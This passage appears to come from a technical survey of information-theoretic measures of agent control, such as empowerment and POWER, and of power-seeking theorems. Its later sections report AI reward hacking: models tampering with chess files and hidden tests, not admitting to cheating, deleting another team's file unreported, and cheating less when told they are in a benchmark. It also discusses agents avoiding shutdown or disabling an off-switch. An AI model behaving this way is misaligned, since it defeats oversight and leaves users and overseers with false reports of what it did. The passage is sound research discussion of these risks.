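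Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the idea to simulated tool use and claimed that intelligent agents, or complex systems in general, tend to follow causal entropic forces. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) calls this claim controversial and uses causal entropy only as a description, in a simple model of a poverty trap. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, Canessa (2013) disputed that the proposal was new, arguing that a simpler model had produced its main relations a decade earlier.

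Kappen (2013) raised a more basic problem in *Comment*. If time moves in discrete steps and the noise is the same in every state, each step adds the same entropy wherever the system starts, so all starting states have equal causal entropy and the force is zero. Boundaries may change this. In the three-by-three room, the centre has 21 two-step paths and a corner has 11, but only because the walls block some moves.

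### Path occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, separate the variety that comes from an agent's choices from the variety that comes from the world. Their agent maximises

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

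The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's next action is, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \ge 0$ set their relative importance. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only measures of this form vary smoothly, are larger for less probable paths, and add up along a path.

An agent that maximises empowerment moves to a state from which it could do many things, and may then stay there. A path-occupying agent has to keep doing different things, because its score depends on the policy it follows. Its score also depends on which actions the designer lists as available. With $\beta = 0$, an agent with a hundred buttons that do nothing can score $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits per step by pressing them at random, although its empowerment is 0. These agents avoid death because the designers give a dead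 agent only one action. If the agent in the fork example kept five available actions on the goal tile, it could score as much there as in the room.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative $\beta$ would approximate empowerment, since it would favour predictable results. A negative $\beta$ would not solve the problem of the hundred buttons, because their results are perfectly predictable.

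Their first experiment used four connected rooms of five by five tiles, with food in one corner of each. An agent could store up to 100 units of energy, lost one unit per step and died at zero. Over episodes of 50,000 steps, the path-occupying agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every tile unless the food provided very little energy. A reward-maximising agent spent most of its time near one food source, even though it took a random action 45 per cent of the time. This rate was chosen to match the path-occupying agent's survival. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment, starting in the centre of a room with 30 units of energy, went back and forth between the middle of the room and the food.

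Another experiment used a cart-pole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it. The agent died if the cart reached the end of the track or the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The path-occupying agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles during an episode of 200,000 steps. The empowerment agent looked three actions ahead, with each action lasting ten time steps, and kept the pole close to upright with constant corrections. Its behaviour varied only because the program estimated empowerment from 300 random samples, and the behaviour became even more regular when the estimate was more precise.

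These comparisons with empowerment rest on maps and descriptions of where the agents went. They show that path occupancy produces more varied behaviour, which is what it maximises. The path-occupying agent in the rooms also planned further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99 that gave it a horizon of roughly 100 steps, while the empowerment agent looked five steps ahead and chose greedily. An empowerment agent that maximised a long-run sum might have travelled further.

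In a variant of the four-room test, every action in one room led to a random neighbouring tile. Agents with a higher $\beta$, the weight on unpredictable states, spent more time in that room. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food.

In another test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta = 0$ the fence was open about half the time, and with $\beta = 1$ almost always. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the agent gained from the pet's unpredictability and would have gained as much from a randomly bouncing ball.

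### POWER

Empowerment gives the same weight to every outcome that the sensor can distinguish. POWER measures how well an agent could do at many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define it by drawing a random reward between 0 and 1 for each state, independently and from the same distribution $X$. For each resulting reward function $R$, they take the return of the best policy from $s$, written $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$, and then average over all the reward functions:

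$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big] - \mathbb{E}[X]\Big).$$

Subtracting $\mathbb{E}[X]$ removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into an average reward per step. The paper then proves that, under certain conditions, optimal policies tend to seek POWER.

If rewards are uniformly distributed, a state that offers no choice has a POWER of 0.5. A state from which the agent can move immediately to any of $k$ states and stay there has a POWER of $k/(k+1)$, the expected value of the highest of $k$ random rewards. Each doubling of the options therefore adds less POWER than the last, although it always adds 1 bit of empowerment. Going from two states to four raises POWER from 0.67 to 0.80, while going from eight to sixteen raises it from 0.89 to 0.94.

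The table shows four measures for the fork example. POWER is for a discount factor close to 1, and the other three are for two steps.

| Where the agent is | Reachable tiles | Causal entropy | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal tile | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Centre of the normal room | 9 | 4.39 bits | 3.17 bits | 0.9 |
| Room where every move is random | 9 | 6.34 bits | 0 bits | 0.5 |

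The discount factor affects POWER much as the horizon affects empowerment. Turner and colleagues compare two states. In the first, the agent must wait one step before choosing among three final states. In the second, it can choose between two at once. With uniform rewards, the first state has a POWER of $0.5 + 0.25\gamma$ and the second has 0.67, so the first has more POWER when $\gamma$ exceeds two thirds. Similarly, the first state has less one-step empowerment (0 bits compared with 1) but more two-step empowerment (1.58 bits compared with 1).

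Empowerment and POWER treat choices along the way differently. Suppose an agent passes through a red or a blue tile and then stops for good on a square or a round one. In one world, red always leads to square and blue to round. In the other, the agent can choose both the colour and the shape. Empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds at every horizon, because it measures only control over the state at the end of the horizon, and there are always two possible end states. POWER is higher in the second world, because an agent that wants blue and square can have both there. With a discount factor of 0.5 and uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 0.67 in the second world and 0.62 in the first.

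Turner and colleagues use examples of this kind to argue that POWER captures control better. They also criticise empowerment for its arbitrary horizon, since in some worlds its value keeps changing depending on whether $n$ is odd or even. They acknowledge that measuring capacity from actions to whole trajectories might fix such cases. In the example with colours and shapes, that change would give 1 bit in the first world and 2 bits in the second. POWER also requires an arbitrary choice of reward distribution. Drawing each state's reward independently treats every detail of the world as equally likely to matter, though people usually care about some details more than others.

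### Reachability and attainable utility

A measure of control can also serve as a penalty alongside an ordinary reward. The agent loses reward when it changes what it could do later. This is meant to prevent side effects, such as a broken vase, without the designer having to list them all in the reward function.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$:

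$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. Relative reachability compares the current state $x$ with a baseline state $b$. It works out how much harder each state $y$ has become to reach, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results over all $K$ states:

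$$\text{penalty}(x, b) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(b; y) - R(x; y)\}.$$

The relative reachability penalty increases with the number of states the agent can no longer reach. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would reach its maximum after the agent broke one vase, so breaking another ninety-nine would not increase it.

The choice of baseline also affects behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two conveyor belts. On the first, a dish of sushi travels towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. On the second, a vase is about to fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it includes a broken vase, so the agent collects its reward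 and then puts the vase back on the belt. Their solution is the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step and projects both forward to catch delayed effects.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and define

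$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent about to be shut down could escape without penalty, because escaping would increase its ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards.

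Two examples show how these penalties differ from empowerment. In the first, a key opens a second room. An agent that maximises empowerment over a long enough horizon will fetch the key. Relative reachability doesn't penalise fetching it, because the agent loses access to nothing, but attainable utility preservation discourages it. In the second, a conveyor belt will carry the agent into a sealed room unless it steps off into an identical one. The agent's empowerment will be the same in either room, but relative reachability penalises stepping off because the agent loses access to every tile in the room the belt leads to.

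In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary reward functions could prevent side effects. The version that learned without a model of the world failed one test by disabling its own off-switch. It compared actions only one step ahead, and disabling the switch early makes little difference over one step. In a simplified case with their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1, compared with 250 if the agent compares staying on with being shut down. With the penalty strength $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the episode and any chance of earning auxiliary rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the method provides no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often an agent will violate a safety target. The method also requires the best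 policy's returns for every auxiliary reward.

Researchers had considered limiting side effects by penalising empowerment itself. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions. For instance, if a designer splits one long move into three short ones, the agent can't travel as far in $n$ actions, so its $n$-step empowerment changes even though its abilities don't.

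### Control and the ability to reach goals

Having influence over the world is different from being able to get what one wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how the two are related for a person whose options depend on a robot's policy. The person has one of $N$ possible goals, and the robot doesn't know which. The paper compares three measures:

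- Empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}(s)$, is the closed-loop capacity from the person's actions to the whole trajectory $\xi$, meaning the sequence of states that follows.
- Individual power is $I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C(s,g)^\zeta$, with $\zeta \ge 1$. The capability $C(s,g)$ is the probability, possibly discounted for delay, that the person would reach goal $g$ if they pursued it. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed this measure, along with a way to aggregate it over time.
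- Goal revelation, $I(G; \xi \mid s)$, is how much an observer who watches the trajectory learns about the person's goal $G$.

The main result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G; \xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The third quantity is the information that the person's actual behaviour transmits to the trajectory, a closed-loop counterpart of effective empowerment. It can't exceed the capacity, and the goal can't reveal itself except through the person's actions. The lower bound $B(s)$ comes from individual power. If people usually reach the goal they pursue, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome. Writing $c = 2^{I_h(s)}/N$, which is the average capability when $\zeta = 1$, and $h_2$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no event, the bound is

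$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h_2(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

when $c$ is at least $1/N$, and 0 otherwise.

This lower bound requires that the person keeps one goal throughout, that all $N$ goals are equally likely to the observer, that no trajectory satisfies two goals, and that no goal is already certain to be met at the start. The analysis also assumes a finite number of steps and that everyone can see the full state. Even under these assumptions, the measures can still differ. Individual power and goal revelation both reach their maximum, $\log_2 N$, if the person can reach every goal with certainty. Empowerment equals them only if the person also has no control over the world beyond what is needed to choose among the $N$ goals.

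Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which a person has high empowerment but cannot achieve any of their goals. The person has three steps to act and four possible goals, each of which is to enter a particular room. One robot policy blocks all the rooms but lets the person flip any of seven irrelevant switches. With eight distinguishable choices per step, including waiting, empowerment is $3 \log_2 8 = 9$ bits. The other policy freezes the switches and opens the rooms. The person can then enter one of four rooms at any of three steps, or wait throughout, which gives 13 trajectories and an empowerment of $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first policy.

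Goal revelation can also fail to measure control. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time and a neutral failure otherwise. Revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well. But the person now never succeeds, and the lower bound $B$ falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

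The measures also diverged in a simulation of 1,000 randomly generated environments, which excluded useless switches and swapped controls. Each environment had 50 states, five goals and eight actions. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the lower bound 0.274. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8 per cent of environments, and revelation and the lower bound in 41.8 per cent. The disagreements were usually small, however. The state with the highest revelation ranked, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

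Real goals often overlap, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on revelation that does not assume separate goals. It compares how often people achieve the goal they pursue with how often a trajectory would satisfy a goal by chance. An operator could estimate both from records of use if the records show what each person was trying to do. They recommend the bound for monitoring a system and not for training it, because a system rewarded on this measurement would have an incentive to distort it.

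## Why agents that maximise reward also tend to seek control

In the fork example, an agent that maximises its return gives up its options to reach the goal tile, which has the only point in the game. Suppose the designer instead gives each of the ten tiles (the goal tile and the nine in the room) a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent collects a tile's reward at every step it spends there. If it gives enough weight to the distant future, it goes to the tile with the highest reward and stays. That tile is in the room nine times in ten, so an agent with a random reward usually makes the same choice as one that maximises empowerment, although its reward has nothing to do with control.

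The general idea is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that very different agents are likely to pursue them. Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for reinforcement learning.

### Counting reward functions

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with a finite number of states.
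- A reward function gives a number to each state, and every way of rearranging those numbers among the states counts equally.
- The agent follows an optimal policy and is far-sighted. In the most widely applicable version, it maximises its average reward per step over an endless future.
- Therefore, most reward functions favour actions that keep more end states reachable, where an end state is one in which the agent can stay forever.

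In the smallest interesting case, an agent can go left to one end state, or right to a junction that leads to two others. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, each end state has the highest reward one time in three, so a far-sighted agent goes right two times in three.

A short-sighted agent has a weaker tendency, because the junction has a reward of its own. Let the rewards be uniform between 0 and 1, with $r_L$ for the left end state, $r_J$ for the junction, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two end states on the right. After multiplying each return by $1-\gamma$, going left is worth $r_L$ and going right is worth $(1-\gamma)\,r_J + \gamma \max(r_1, r_2)$. The chance that a uniform $r_L$ falls below a number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so

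$$P(\text{right is optimal}) = \frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

With a discount factor of 0, the agent is equally likely to go either way. At 0.9 it goes right 65 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches two thirds as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues' result doesn't depend on a particular distribution. They define a reward function's orbit as the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its values. "Most" means that in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the one action as favour the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A fruit has the highest value in four of them, and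 death has it in the other two.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes death the best ending. Swapping its rewards for death and the cherry gives a new reward function that makes the cherry best, which requires survival. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many must favour survival as favour death.

The swap works at every discount factor only if the larger set of futures contains an exact copy of the smaller one, including how long each future takes to unfold. Few environments meet this condition. An agent that maximises its average reward is easier to analyse, because the rewards it collects before it reaches its final state or cycle of states do not affect that average.

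Turner and colleagues apply this version of the theorem to the full game of Pac-Man. In their example, a ghost will kill the player if the player moves left, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. They keep the game's rules fixed, vary the reward function, and show that most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death. Few of those reward functions resemble the game's normal score. The same reasoning applies to an agent that someone can switch off, if being switched off is a single state that the agent can never leave.

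The theorem doesn't imply that an optimal agent always moves to the state with the most POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. A building with two doors produces these numbers. One door opens into a hall with two end tiles. The other opens into a side room with one end tile and a one-way passage to the hall. An agent in the side room can reach all three end tiles, so it has more POWER there. But two times in three the best tile is in the hall, and the agent reaches it sooner by going straight to the hall.

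### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are almost never optimal in complicated environments, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure has adjustable settings, such as the reward function used to train it. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings make it favour the first set, some rearrangement of those settings makes it favour the second. If $n$ different rearrangements do this, and they never produce the same settings twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

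In the Pac-Man example, a procedure that always picks the ending with the highest reward is retargetable from death to fruit. So is a procedure that reads a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because changing its settings doesn't affect its choice.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player can move in four directions or jump. If an agent picks its first move by the reward attached to each move, at least four times as many reward functions favour some other move as favour going down. The same ratio holds for a simple learning algorithm that tries the moves and estimates their rewards. But if the player will die unless it goes down, and the rewards depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour going down, because survival leaves more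 final outcomes open. The tendency to keep options open therefore depends on whether rewards are attached to individual actions or to their long-run results.

Retargetability is a property of the training process, not of the trained agent that might seek power. Turner and Tadepalli speculate, but don't prove, that different rewards in training would give a capable agent different internal goals, so the theorem would apply to those goals too. A training process that produced the same goals whatever the reward would resemble the stubborn procedure.

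### Which reward functions count

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed case against drawing practical conclusions from these theorems. He raises five objections, which he calls designer neutrality, amorality, the wise fool problem, premise shifting and threat durability. He is responding to the argument that advanced AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but most of his objections apply to any use of the theorems to predict behaviour.

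Designer neutrality concerns the premise that all rearrangements of rewards among states count equally. Designers usually start from something they want, such as a high score, and don't choose a reward function by shuffling numbers. A rule for the score gives similar rewards to similar states, but a random rearrangement of the Pac-Man score might give a high reward to one layout of pellets and ghosts and nothing to an almost identical one.

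In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent is motivated by its own reward function, regardless of what most rearrangements of those rewards would favour. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange those values, 18 make a crime the best option, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one. The count would matter only if slightly different upbringings could easily have produced the rearranged values.

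Turner and colleagues accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may still be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful kinds of power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also requires the rearranged settings to be among those under consideration, so it doesn't apply if a designer would never use them. The theorems therefore give a count of reward functions, and turning that count into a probability requires evidence about how designers choose rewards and what agents learn from them.

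The amorality objection is that the theorems have little bearing on agents that understand and care about right and wrong. Thorstad argues that even existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so one can't assume that more capable systems will lack moral understanding. A system could understand moral reasons without being moved by them, but Thorstad replies that anyone who expects this of advanced systems has to argue for it.

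The wise fool problem is the objection that the argument assumes agents clever enough to overpower humanity but models them with simple reinforcement learning. Retargetability partly answers this objection because it covers procedures that don't maximise anything. But it doesn't show that a sophisticated agent, which could weigh reasons for and against being switched off, would still be retargetable in the required way.

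Premise shifting concerns what the theorems conclude, which is that many agents would avoid being switched off or losing options, not that they would take control from anyone else. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An agent could seek POWER, in their sense, to benefit people or save whales. Keeping options open can also be harmless. For example, Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies would tend to avoid breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

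### How states are counted

The theorems' predictions depend on the number of states, so describing the same situation with more or fewer states can change them. In the three-ending version of Pac-Man, death is one ending and the fruits are the other two. Suppose the player could choose among three differently coloured game-over screens after dying, each with its own reward. There would then be five endings, and a far-sighted agent with independent random rewards would choose death three times in five.

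Thorstad's threat durability objection uses a larger example of this kind, called Dreamland. A designer replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as different stages of counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. The designer could then easily remove the danger by telling the agent about Dreamland.

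A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states and value them about equally. Thorstad answers that this reply gives up the method of counting states. If many similar states in Dreamland should count as roughly one, then the fact that being switched off is only one state shows little about whether agents will avoid it.

Including a log of all past actions in the state also changes the count. Suppose the agent in the fork example still has five actions available on the goal tile. With the log, each action leads to a new state wherever the agent is, because the log records which action it took. If each of these states has an independent random reward, the goal tile has as much POWER as the room, and the agent has no general tendency to go right.

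An agent's sensors, and the way it represents what they register, determine which states its reward can distinguish. We can therefore check how many states there are for a given agent, and some descriptions of those states are better than others. However, two agents in the same world may have different tendencies because one agent's reward depends on more detail.

Empowerment has the same weakness because it depends on the choice of sensor. If the agent's sensor read the action log, every tile, including the goal tile, would have a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits.

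### Power without a reward at every step

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim with a more general model. The agent makes a series of choices that lead to one of a finite number of outcomes, and it cares only about the outcome. Each option gives it access to a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. The agent's preferences are random, subject to three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

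Such an agent is more likely than not to choose one option over another if it offers all the same lotteries plus some extra ones. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might with more money or energy, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival usually counts as a gain in power, because a surviving agent could do nothing and so produce the same lottery as if it had died. These results don't assume a reward at each step or a discount factor.

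Real options are rarely nested this neatly, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will prefer. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

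| The agent's preferences | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, while one that is hard to please prefers the boost, so neither option gives more power to both agents. POWER ranks every pair of states, but only for a chosen distribution of rewards.

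Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in some situations, and that this is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a realistic chance of gaining nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome would do well under almost any preferences. In a world with many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet life, so convergence is less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

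### Two agents with unrelated goals

One agent can have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping someone else suggested. Each therefore has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when people want different toppings and won't give way.

Agents can compete for control even when their goals aren't opposed. Suppose a switch has two positions, and each position gives each of two agents an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The agent that controls the switch picks the better position for itself and gets 0.67 on average. The other agent gets 0.50 on average, because the choice doesn't depend on its rewards. Each agent therefore has a reason to seek control of the switch, even though neither gains from the other's losses.

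Harris (2022), in *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems*, studied this kind of competition by extending POWER to two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The AI learns much faster than the human, so it can treat the human's policy as fixed and find the best response to it. When the agents had independent goals on a three-by-three grid, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. In a later experiment on a more complicated grid, preventing the agents from standing on the same tile made this conflict stronger.

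These experiments support the idea that agents with unrelated goals can compete for the same useful positions. But the experiments cover only small grids, randomly generated rewards and one agent with a built-in advantage, so they don't show how often such competition would arise elsewhere. Turner and colleagues don't answer this with their theorems either, and they write that they do not yet understand formally when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

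### Empowerment as a reward function

A reward maximiser may seek control as a means to its goal, but an agent can also receive control itself as its reward. Once the environment's dynamics and every other agent's policy are fixed, each state has a definite empowerment. A programmer can calculate these values, store them in a table and define

$$R(s) = \mathfrak{E}_n(s).$$

In the fork example, with a two-step horizon, this gives a reward of 0 for the goal tile and 3.17 for the centre of the room. As long as nothing changes, an agent that uses the table behaves exactly like one that recalculates empowerment at every step and follows the same decision rule.

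An agent that uses a fixed table of one-step empowerment values as rewards behaves differently from one that recalculates empowerment once the environment or an opponent changes. For example, a second player might start freezing anyone who reaches the centre of the room. The old table still gives the centre a reward of 2.32, so the first agent goes there and gets stuck. If the other agent has a correct model of the second player, it calculates 0 bits for the centre and stays at the middle of a wall, which has 2.00 bits. If its model is out of date, it also goes to the centre and gets stuck.

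A stronger opponent lowers an agent's expected return but does not change an explicit reward function. For example, a goal worth one point is still worth one point after a stronger goalkeeper arrives. With empowerment, the opponent changes the reward function itself, so an opponent that keeps learning keeps changing the rewards that the agent is trying to learn to maximise.

This difference would disappear mathematically if the description of the state included the dynamics and the other agents' policies, because empowerment would then be a single fixed function of that larger state. The practical difference would remain, because the designer of an explicit reward function decides which results are worth more, while the designer of a controllability objective chooses the actions, sensor and horizon, and the environment determines each state's score.

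Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's own policy, so it doesn't fit into such a table. Two agents with the same state and dynamics have different effective empowerment if one always stays still and the other varies its actions. No fixed reward for states and actions can reproduce this objective. In a finite Markov decision process, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action in each state. But any deterministic policy has an effective one-step empowerment of 0 bits everywhere in the room, the lowest value possible.

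## How game-playing rewards fail

An agent trained on an explicit reward function may do something its designer didn't intend. Training on a game's score works only if the score measures what the designer wants, the trained agent pursues that score, and its opponents in training resemble the ones it meets later. Each of these conditions has failed in practice, and a better reward function would fix only some of the failures.

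### Scores that miss what the designer wants

The best-known case is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in 2016. They had trained it on the score of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored higher than human players.

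Suppose a target in a racing game is worth 1 point and reappears every ten steps, while finishing the race takes 100 steps, earns 50 points and ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling to hit the target forever is worth $1/(1-0.99^{10}) \approx 10.5$ points and finishing is worth $50 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 18.3$, so the agent finishes. With a discount factor of 0.999, which gives more weight to future rewards, circling is worth about 100.5 points and finishing about 45.2, so the agent circles and never finishes the race.

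Here the reward function was at fault, and rewarding only the finishing position would have fixed it. But an agent that steers at random may almost never finish, leaving it no reward to learn from. Designers often add points along the way for this reason.

Rewarding only a win also makes the reward depend on the program that records who won, which the agent may be able to change. In 2025, Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of playing it. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. o3 hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs and never won normally.

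These models were following an instruction, and nobody was training them on the result of the game, so the experiment doesn't show that a chess reward produces tampering. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning problems, suggests a possible link to training. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them for matching the correct final answer. The paper points out that under this reward, a model that can't work out an answer does better to guess and check than to give up, and an answer it finds by searching gets the same reward as one it derives. The paper presents this as a conjecture and proposes a controlled training experiment to test it.

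One comparison gives the conjecture some support. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models with access to software tools exploited flaws in their tasks. Rates ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to its model V3, which had a rate of 0.6 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, calls the comparison suggestive but notes that it covers a single family of models.

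Newer models also hack their rewards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR warns that the prompts in a test can affect how often a model cheats. A month later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that five frontier models it had given cybersecurity tasks had all cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

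By the end of 2026, cheating rates differed widely between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent by Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 per cent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes one of the 25 scenarios, in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

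A model that rarely takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may take them more often in ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

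A better reward function only partly prevents this kind of cheating. The designer wants a working program, but the reward has to depend on some record of whether the program works, such as a set of tests. Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach prevents one form of it. A monitor can also look for cheating during training and subtract reward when it finds some. But Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the monitor's verdict then becomes part of the reward, so training can favour hacks that the monitor misses.

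An alternative method uses a monitor to detect hacks during training and confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which are then deleted. In experiments, this also removed hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments covered only small models and simple monitors.

### Agents that pursue something other than their reward

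An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gives points, and it is worth 10. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach.

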